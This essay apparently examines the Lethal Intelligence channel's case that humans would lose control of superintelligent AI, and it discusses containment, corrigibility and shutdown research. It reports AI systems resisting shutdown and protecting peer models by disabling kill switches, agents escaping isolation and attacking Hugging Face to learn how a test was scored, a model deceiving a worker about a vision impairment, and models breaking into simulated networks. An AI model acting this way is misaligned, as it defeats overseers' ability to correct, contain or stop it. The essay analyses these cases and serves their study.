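# Lethal Intelligence on losing control of AI that surpasses human intelligence

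## The channel and its argument in outline

Michael Zafiris created Lethal Intelligence, a YouTube channel of animated explainers and podcasts about the danger advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses to human life. Its main work is the Lethal Intelligence Guide, an animated introduction to existential risk from AI, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The channel argues that people could not correct, contain or switch off an AI much smarter than they are, that they would get no second attempt, and that extinction is the default result.

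The Guide was on YouTube by 18 December 2024, when Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, linked to it in his show notes as the ultimate animated introduction to the subject, according to mypodcastdata's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*. His notes of 1 October had described the website LethalIntelligence.ai as a directory of people good at explaining doom, which suggests that the project was known for collecting other people's explanations before it was known for its own. Shapira recommended the Guide again in *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, a debate with a political writer who doubts the case for doom, and played a clip from the channel on another episode of Doom Debates. He has since become Zafiris's colleague, so his praise is evidence of the Guide's standing among people already worried about AI, but not of how many others have watched it. AISafety.com's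 directory *Media channels*, last updated in March 2026, lists Lethal Intelligence among several dozen outlets, including two better-known makers of explainer videos, Robert Miles and Rational Animations.

Since July 2025 Zafiris has also co-hosted Warning Shots, a weekly show on AI risk news, with Shapira and John Sherman, a former investigative journalist who runs the YouTube channel the AI Risk Network. A warning shot usually means a harmful but survivable AI incident that could prompt people to act, but the hosts use the phrase more loosely. Shapira (2025) posted the first episode, *Zuck's Superintelligence Agenda is a SCANDAL*, on 22 July. Its main warning shot was a statement by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that the company was going for superintelligence. The AI Risk Network's *Warning Shots* page has notes on later episodes, which cover layoffs, chip smuggling, household robots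 and military networks. The network's writers quote some of Zafiris's remarks in these notes and paraphrase the rest.

Zafiris wants AI development slowed, though he admitted on the show that he uses AI for medical advice. In April 2026 he and his co-hosts supported, in principle, making new data centres harder to build, and he added that the profits don't go to the people who bear the burden on electricity, water and land. He has called politics "the fog machine obscuring the bigger fire". The three hosts don't agree on everything. Shapira expects AI to raise average wages, at least for now, while Zafiris asks how the extra money would reach a person whose work nobody needs.

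Other people are now making similar, well-funded videos. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described safety groups that train and sponsor online creators. One of them, the British nonprofit ControlAI, had drawn just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for one paid collaboration with a YouTuber. The newspaper also reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity as a whole.

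### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, though writers draw the line in different places. In their video *What if AI just keeps getting smarter*, Rational Animations and ControlAI count an AI as an AGI if it could do whatever a human could do on a computer.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The argument is about superintelligence, even where people in this field speak of "the dangers of AGI", because an AI that only matched a competent office worker would not obviously be beyond human control. AGI could lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems upgrade themselves and each improved version helps make the next. If that process works and runs quickly, superintelligence could follow soon after AGI.

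Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. The definition includes both because a system might behave exactly as its makers wish while they are watching, yet have goals that would lead it to act otherwise once they could no longer interfere.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, contain or switch off an AI system and cannot regain that ability. This definition excludes much of what makes the news. In April 2026 the Warning Shots hosts discussed a group of Discord users who had guessed the web address of Mythos, an Anthropic model restricted to a few dozen large firms, and had used it for weeks. That was a security failure, but people were still running the model and could still turn it off. Loss of control can also be gradual. Governments could hand over one function after another to AI agents until nobody could take those functions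 back, which would meet the definition as fully as an AI's escape from a laboratory.

### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. If work on AI continues, people will build AI far smarter than themselves.
2. When one side is far smarter than the other, the smarter side decides what happens.
3. People could then not correct, contain or switch off the AI.
4. Its goals will not reliably be ours.
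5. Nobody gets to try again after a failure.

Therefore extinction is the default result.

Zafiris never sets out the steps in this order on Warning Shots. He argues from the week's headlines, and the numbered steps are reconstructed from what he says about them. He states some of the steps almost word for word, but others have to be filled in from older writers.

He mostly takes for granted that AI will overtake people. After a humanoid robot ran a half marathon faster than any human, he said that the mechanical platform was now proven and that the cognitive systems were improving separately and faster. In his view, robots will be able to build robots when the two are combined, which he does not expect to take decades. Elsewhere he says "once these systems get smart enough to improve themselves", rather than "if". Readers who want reasons have to go to *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine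 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. MIRI points to the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. One system, AlphaGo Zero, went from no knowledge of the game to far beyond any human player in three days, without studying human games. MIRI also argues that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, so nothing suggests that the human brain is near the upper limit of intelligence. The premise assumes that people continue the work. If they stopped, the rest of the argument would not apply, which is why those who accept it tend to ask for a halt or a delay.

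Zafiris illustrates the claim that the smarter side decides what happens with an image of people as passengers. Discussing AI systems that outdo emergency physicians at triage and detect pancreatic cancer three years before doctors can, he said, "Today it's a miracle. Tomorrow we're just along for the ride." He also thinks the race between the United States and China will stop mattering once AI can improve itself, because "uncontrolled intelligence doesn't care about passwords". Neither remark states the general principle that superior intelligence brings decisive power, meaning enough advantage over everyone else to settle outcomes against their opposition, so the premise in that form is a reconstruction. Shapira comes closer to stating it when he says he does not believe that disempowering the human race is much harder than finding software flaws better than the best human hackers can.

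Zafiris is most explicit about containment. In April 2026 he retold a story circulating among researchers about the model Mythos. One of them had left it running in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and while he was out eating a sandwich he received a message from the model, in effect announcing that it had got out. Zafiris compared this to locking a dangerous creature in a cage in your laboratory, walking to the park and finding it next to you on a bench. The breach disturbed him less than the attitude he read into it, of a system starting to treat walls and rules as problems to solve. In the same month he described the present safety architecture as Swiss cheese, in response to an experiment on shutdown. By The AI Risk Network's account, researchers told seven leading models that another AI faced shutdown, and all seven schemed to protect it, in some cases by disabling kill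 switches. His concern about correcting AI is more gradual and political. When the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of its government operations within two years, he called such systems an on-ramp, and worried that the public's chance to change course narrows with each function handed over. All these cases lack what is technically called corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown.

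Zafiris's comments on goals only partly support the premise, which requires an AI whose own goals differ from what anyone intended. He discussed a criminal investigation that Florida's attorney general had opened into OpenAI because ChatGPT had discussed plans for a school shooting with one user, in a conversation of more than 13,000 messages. Zafiris rejected the hope that a more intelligent system would refuse to help. In the network's paraphrase, intelligence does not automatically produce aligned values, and a more capable system would simply be more effective at the plan. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. But in this example the murderous aim is a human's, and the machine goes along with it. The shutdown experiment fits the premise better, since nobody had told the models to protect their peers. So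 does an analogy from an episode on companies that film people at home to train their models, in which a child learns things from us that nobody chose to teach it. Zafiris compared the practice to raising a child with hidden cameras in every room, so that it learns how people behave when they think they are unobserved, and then handing it the keys to the economy.

His clearest statement about second chances is a comparison with the dot-com bubble. When that burst, the world lost some search engines and online shops. He argued that if companies overbuild towards a system that can plan, deceive and improve itself, the failure will be much harder to recover from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher whose institute later became MIRI, goes further and rules out recovery. He wrote in TIME in March 2023 that no one can learn from a failed first attempt at superhuman intelligence, "because you are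 dead". On this view, AI safety cannot advance by failing and trying again, as other fields have, at least not at its first critical try, the first time its methods must work on an AI able to overpower people if they fail.

The argument still needs a reason why people would die if they lost control of a superintelligence whose goals differ from theirs, since such an AI might leave them alone. The usual reason given is instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. People live among resources that an AI could use. An analogy for this step came up on Warning Shots in May 2026, though it originated with a Chinese scientist rather than Zafiris. At an event that Senator Bernie Sanders held in Washington, the scientist observed that humans pave over anthills because they have things to build, not because they hate ants.

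"Default" here means the result to expect unless somebody does something specific to prevent it. Writers who share the premises differ over how firm that expectation is. Rational Animations and ControlAI tell their viewers that human extinction is avoidable, but that people must act to avoid it. MIRI is more definite that extinction will follow if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their present understanding and methods.

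The argument needs all of its premises, so a sceptic has to reject only one to escape the conclusion. Shapira calls the argument the "doom train" and asks his guests where they get off. With Hanania he went through a list of stops, most of which correspond to a premise. If intelligence brings diminishing returns, being smarter may not decide who wins. If several superintelligent AIs hold one another in check, perhaps no single one will escape control. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, or if AI is simply benevolent, its goals may suit us. And if an AI seeks power only when somebody programs it to, the argument no longer connects strange goals to human deaths. But someone who accepts the first three premises and rejects the rest still expects people to lose control, and only hopes that the outcome will be benign.

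### Where the ideas come from

Almost none of this argument is original to the channel, and Zafiris acknowledges his sources. When SoftBank announced data centres that robots would build and run, he cited an old scenario of Yudkowsky's in which computing hardware ends up covering the surface of the planet. The scholarly history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* treats Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the two prominent researchers of the period in which the field acquired its research centres and much of its vocabulary. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI itself. Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence their standard form, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out how a single AI might gain a decisive advantage and why people would struggle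 to control it. The insistence that there is only one attempt comes mainly from Yudkowsky, and work on corrigibility began largely at MIRI. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, they turned to public communication after decades of research because they thought the research would come too late. Zafiris's contribution is the presentation. He animates the argument for people who will never read Bostrom, replaces its technical terms with images of cages, children and park benches, and tests it against the news every week on Warning Shots. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI research nonprofit Palisade Research, made the case for such work when he warned a room of video makers in Berkeley that "no one will understand you" if they talk to ordinary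 people about recursive self-improvement or "mesa-optimizers".

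## Does greater intelligence give decisive power?

Zafiris's image of people as passengers, with whoever is far smarter driving, treats intelligence as a kind of power. This requires a broad definition of intelligence as skill at steering events towards a goal, which includes planning, inventing, and understanding and persuading other people, as well as solving equations. Intelligence in the everyday sense does not seem to bring such power, since mathematics professors do not run the world and few heads of state are the cleverest people in their countries. According to the notes to Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview with MIRI's Malo Bourgon, intelligence also covers more than abstract reasoning, and superintelligence would concentrate power in whoever controlled it.

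If intelligence simply means getting one's way, as in the broader definition, then the premise that the more intelligent side gets its way is true by definition. For the premise to be substantive, it must separate skill from the resources it uses, since even a brilliant general loses without an army. The claim has to be that enough skill can turn a small stock of resources, such as some computing time and an internet connection, into a very large one before anyone can stop it.

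The usual evidence that greater intelligence gives decisive power comes from comparing people with other apes. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's, and people decide how much forest chimpanzees keep. At the start of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas themselves, and that humanity's fate would come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. But this is a single case, and the difference in power took a very long time to appear.

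Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In his account, whether a single AI gains one depends on how quickly it improves. If a system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, a rival only a few months behind is too late. Several AIs of similar strength become more likely if the process takes decades, because rivals can copy, spy and catch up. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has said that superintelligent AI would be "something approaching absolute power", according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, an older introduction for lay readers.

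### From thinking to acting

An AI starts out as software on somebody else's computers, so the premise depends on it having some way to gain power in the world. One advantage is speed. MIRI points out in *The Problem* that AI systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than people do, and sees no reason they would lose this advantage once they match the best scientists.

An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person would do almost a year of thinking in a week, but a cell culture that needs three days to grow would still need three days. Suppose a project would take a human team 20 weeks, half of it thinking and half laboratory work. The AI would finish the thinking in about a day and a half, but the laboratory work would still take ten weeks, so the project would go only about twice as fast. If nine-tenths of the project were thinking, it would take under two and a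 half weeks, more than eight times as fast. Speed would therefore help most in software, finance and hacking, where nearly all the work happens inside computers, and least in building factories.

Copying multiplies the effect of greater intelligence. A skilled person takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as it has chips for. MIRI observes that developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many processors, while the width of the birth canal held back the evolution of larger human brains. An AI acting on its own would need to get access to chips. *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, an explainer by the campaign group PauseAI, describes an AI that first hacks other computers and may later build its own.

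An AI could make money by hacking or doing skilled remote work, and use it to hire people. Many people already take jobs from employers they have never met. An AI could pay them to rent premises, receive parcels or run laboratory equipment without telling them what the work was for. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a small early case from a safety test, in which the model told a freelance worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. An AI might also win over engineers and officials who control things that money can't buy.

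An AI needs electricity and chips, so it would depend on the people who run power stations and chip factories unless robots could replace them. New technology is the hardest part to assess, because an AI far better than human scientists might find weapons or ways of manufacturing that nobody has thought of, and nobody can check that in advance. Why an AI would want power in the first place is a separate question, covered by the premises about control and goals.

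### What current systems can do

Hacking is the part of this route with the best evidence. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested models on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then built harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, took five months to build and had no planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

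Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while one took just over five hours and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

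*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, the network was small and had no real users, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. However, AISI thought that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve the results. In tests by the security firm Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any in the top tier. So AI can now cheaply take access that nobody granted it, at least where nobody is fighting back, but controlling one simulated company is still far from having decisive power.

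A bid for decisive power would be a long project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, most of them in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, in a little under two years.

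That extrapolation needs care. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples on METR's chart do not represent equal progress.

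A larger doubt is whether AI's gains on tasks with checkable answers extend to tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Gaining power over opponents is probably more like these judgement tasks than like coding with a checkable answer.

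The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) made a similar complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work with horizons extrapolated from METR's measure, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. On Naam's figures the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. If real-world horizons were doubling as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about a year and a half.

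### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades as electricity did, think measures of intelligence don't capture what matters, which is power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment and distinguish it from capability. A capable system gains power when somebody connects it to money, machinery or authority, which people can refuse to do. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that extra intelligence helps much with some important tasks, and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

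Defenders of the premise can accept the distinction between capability and power and still doubt that people would refuse. Companies connect AI to their systems because it is profitable. In the Zero Energy test, models obtained access without anyone's permission. An AI that could pay people for harmless-looking work would have little need to talk them into harming themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that the move from capability to power happens outside the AI, takes time and produces signs that people can notice.

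Another objection concerns the comparison with apes. For most of our species' existence, people had brains much like today's but no great power over the rest of nature. Farming, cities and machines came late, from knowledge that built up over many generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that individual cleverness explains little of what people have achieved. One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who died of malnutrition in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived there on the same plants because earlier generations had passed down how to prepare them. If human dominance rests on culture and institutions, a single very clever mind would not automatically gain the same power.

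But unlike Burke and Wills, who arrived as strangers, an AI learns from much of what people have written down, and thousands of copies can divide up work and share their findings as an institution's staff do. Henrich's argument gives strong reason to doubt that a lone genius machine would have decisive power, but much less reason to doubt that a large population of AIs working inside the human economy would. Those AIs would at first depend on things that people built and maintain, and people might still be able to cut off their access.

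Physical bottlenecks make a takeover within days implausible if it requires new factories, as the arithmetic of the laboratory project suggests. An AI could get around some of these bottlenecks by using existing factories, running many experiments at once and choosing experiments better. Even where delay is unavoidable, it helps people only if they use the time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI-driven change will demand decisions much faster than human institutions normally make them, with no time for slow trial and error.

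Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says AI lets defenders find and fix weaknesses "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in one month. Horne's colleague Dave Chismon nevertheless thinks AI favours the attacker for now (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can tell at once whether a break-in worked, while a defender often can't tell whether a defence worked and has to experiment on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. So a person has to weigh each defensive action, while attackers can automate. These reasons have little to do with intelligence. In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since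 September, though Martin (2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*) adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new.

A balance of power between several AIs would not protect people unless some of the AIs reliably took people's side, just as rivalry between human nations has not given gorillas a say in their own future.

### Power that people hand over

People could also lose power without any AI seizing it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explain how in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Elections and consumer choice also push these systems to serve people, but much of their influence comes from the systems' need for people.

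AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes the need for people to do it. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them with AI, and a government that waits for human officials falls behind its rivals. Once a state draws most of its revenue from AI companies instead of taxes on wages, it has less reason to listen to its citizens. Some oil-rich governments already come close to this. Changes in one system speed up changes in the others, because firms that have grown rich on AI can lobby for looser rules and pay for the media that people see. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it. People might foresee the result and still carry on, because whoever stopped first would lose out to the rest.

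This route requires much less of AI than Bostrom's does. AI has to be better value than people at most work, but it doesn't have to outwit anyone or plan anything. This could happen even if adoption is slow. It begins when people decide to connect AI to money and authority, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on that same decision for safety. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if they still owned the machines, elected the governments and had years to pass laws, because property and votes depend on institutions to enforce them, and AI would increasingly run those institutions. The United Arab Emirates' plan to hand government work to AI agents would be an early step in this direction. Its officials could presumably reverse it today, but that will be harder once the people who knew how to do the work have left.

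## Could people correct, contain or switch off a superhuman AI?

An AI that already had decisive power could ignore anyone's orders. People would have a better chance earlier, while it still ran on computers they controlled. At that stage they could try to change its goals, limit what it could reach, or stop it. One of these methods can fail while another still works. For example, an AI might get out of its sandbox but still obey an order to stop.

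The argument that correction, containment and shutdown would all fail starts from instrumental convergence. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any objective will acquire other aims, including self-preservation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that even a robot that doesn't care whether it survives would have to avoid destruction if being destroyed would stop it doing its job. As co-author Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In Bostrom's standard version of instrumental convergence, from 2012, the means that serve most goals also include keeping the goals an agent already has.

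### Changing its goals

Suppose an AI's goal is to make a delivery network as fast as possible, and its owners want to change that goal to making the network safe. The change would slow deliveries, so under its current goal the AI has a reason to prevent the change or to pretend that it has worked.

Zafiris made his "Swiss cheese" remark about this kind of problem. In The AI Risk Network's account of the episode, developers mostly respond to unwanted behaviour by layering instructions on top of a model, and these instructions don't cover goals that arise unprompted from a situation. That is only partly fair, since developers also change the model itself by training it to behave well. But training rewards behaviour, and a model that understood the training and aimed to preserve a different goal would also behave well.

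People would instead want a corrigible AI. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the requirements in 2015. Such an AI tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops, which matters a great deal if it will help to build its own successor. In *AI corrigibility debate*, which Shapira hosted, Max Harms of MIRI described an AI that regards itself as a tool for its owner's ends and keeps the owner informed and in charge.

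Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, since any other goal would give it reasons to resist correction. Nobody knows whether this would work. The notes to his October 2025 interview with podcast host Robert Wilbin mention no benchmarks, training runs or papers that test the idea.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that instrumental convergence proves much less than people think. An AI may have many goals, possibly including respect for human wishes. If the delivery AI cares about both speed and what its owners want, resisting them would serve one goal and damage the other. Thorstad adds that existential catastrophe would itself frustrate many goals. To expect an AI to continue towards catastrophe despite people's protests, one has to assume that it gives human welfare little or no weight.

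He is right about the logic, so the claim that people couldn't correct a superintelligence depends on the claim that its goals won't reliably match ours. Someone who thinks developers will get an AI's goals roughly right has little reason to expect it to resist correction.

### Limiting what it can reach

Zafiris based his doubts about containment on a secondhand story, Mythos's escape from its sandbox, but much better evidence arrived in the summer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had managed to communicate with one another, although the company had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test they were taking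 was scored.

The legal scholar Peter Salib told Lawfare that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face got in touch. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot".

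So AI systems well short of superintelligence can break out of confinement in large numbers, without any hostility to people, because something outside would help with a task. That supports Zafiris's view that AI is starting to treat barriers as problems to solve. But these agents were pursuing a test score, and the attack wound down once many of their runs had ended. The incident is evidence that one leading company contained and monitored its systems poorly, but it doesn't establish whether a superintelligence could escape from something built with far more care.

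A sceptic can reasonably reply that laboratories should contain a dangerous model better, by running it on machines with no outside connection, in a guarded building, and letting only a few people see its output. Shapira doubts that companies can do this. After Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of its own source code, he asked how the company could contain something that was trying to escape. He thinks defenders probably have the advantage in cyberspace itself, but he expects attackers to win when they can act outside it, for example by deceiving staff.

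Even in the best container, a superintelligent AI could still deceive staff, because somebody has to read what it writes. Sealing it off and never consulting it would be safe, but would make it useless. If people let it design a drug or write software, that work would leave the container, and they would have to check work that they couldn't have done themselves. Strict containment might give people time to study a new system, but it is hard to see any company keeping it up for years when there is so much money to be made from connecting AI to the world.

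### Switching it off

According to The AI Risk Network's (2025) notes to a November 2025 episode of Warning Shots, the episode explains "why every intelligent system learns" not to let people turn it off. The notes are written on behalf of all three hosts and describe self-preservation as a drive that seems to emerge from intelligence itself. This is a stronger claim than Omohundro's, and the argument doesn't depend on it, because an AI with no survival drive would still have a reason to avoid shutdown if it had unfinished work.

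Shutting down an AI could also become impractical even if the AI didn't resist. In *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, Anthony Aguirre compares AI that has spread through people's lives to social media or the internet, which nobody can simply turn off.

Soares and colleagues found it surprisingly hard, even in theory, to design an AI that accepts a shutdown button. Suppose an AI expects 10 units of value from finishing its task, and its designers also give it some value for shutting down when somebody presses the button. If they set that value at 8, the AI does better by keeping people away from the button. If they set it at 12, the AI does better by making somebody press it, perhaps by frightening them. At exactly 10, the AI is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, and Soares and colleagues studied ways of holding it there. But an indifferent AI will let the button break if maintaining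 it takes any effort or resources, and it has no reason to put a button in any new AI it builds. None of their proposals met all the requirements.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the AI unsure of what people want. In their Off-Switch Game, a robot's only aim is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide.

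Suppose the robot's planned action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers to a human who judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore has an incentive to leave its off switch alone.

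But people make mistakes. If the human judges wrongly with probability *e*, deferring yields 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only when *e* is below 0.4. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good expects 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10*e* from deferring, so it defers only when *e* is below 0.05. In this example, the robot defers only when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot certain that the action is good gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and loses by deferring to anyone else.

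*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows her to be irrational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. This is a problem if the robot is a superintelligence, which might come to regard all of us as that toddler. The game also assumes that the robot's only aim is the human's good, which is most of what alignment is supposed to achieve. It offers a way to keep an AI with that aim open to correction, but doesn't help with an AI that has other aims.

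The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalized the difficulty in 2024. His shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that, under six assumptions about the agent's preferences, an agent that expects a better outcome from running than from shutting down will reliably prevent people from pressing the button. If it expects a better outcome from shutting down, it will reliably press the button itself.

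One of the six assumptions is that the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad thinks this fails once people can ask the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it on request. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if asked. An urgent request would also be evidence to the AI that it might be about to do great harm, as in the Off-Switch Game. This objection again works if the AI cares about people's wishes. Thorstad doesn't think it has to care perfectly, and notes that his dog often disobeys him but won't eat him.

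Thornley later looked for agents to which the theorem does not apply. They would have preferences between runs of the same length, but none between a shorter run and a longer one, so they would gain nothing by delaying shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained such agents in gridworlds, small games on a grid in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. They measured an agent's neutrality as −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*), summed over the possible game lengths *l*, which is highest when the agent makes every length equally likely. They measured its usefulness by comparing the number of coins it collected with the most it could have collected at each length. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

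Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent less effective. If the short game offers one coin and the long game ten, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects ten, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5. The loss grows with the number of coins in the long game. Companies that want AI to keep working for as long as it is useful may not accept this handicap, and success in a gridworld does not show that the method would work on a superintelligence.

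Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider how a trained AI would act in a new situation where it could shut down. They assume that the AI is equally likely to have learned any set of values that fits its training. For any such set that favours shutdown, one can swap the value of being off with the value of a state to which the AI could keep returning. The new set fits the training just as well and, if the AI cares enough about the future, favours staying on. When there are many such states, few of the sets that fit the training favour shutdown. Thorstad finds the starting assumption implausible because AI systems apply what they learn to similar cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

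### Do current models resist shutdown?

Palisade Research began reporting tests of whether AI models resist being shut down in 2025. In the fullest version, as Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other".

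Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that the models were simply confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro but counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied 7% of the time with no advance instruction about shutdown, and 84% when told beforehand to allow it. When the researchers made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still did so when they said that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The clarified instruction also removed all resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

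The model's written reasoning fitted this explanation. When it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it reasoned about how to finish the maths or save its work. In 89% of those failures it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that such behaviour points to accidents from unclear orders more than to a model pursuing its own agenda. They didn't claim their wording would work everywhere, and some resistance remained when they tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own set-up.

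A commenter on their post replied that a model which avoids shutdown in order to finish its maths is doing what instrumental convergence predicts. That seems right. The reply from Google DeepMind weakens the Warning Shots hosts' preferred explanation, a survival instinct, but Omohundro's argument does not depend on one. The tests do show that today's models usually obey a clear order to stop rather than finish the task. Whether they will still do so after much more training on long, difficult projects is unknown.

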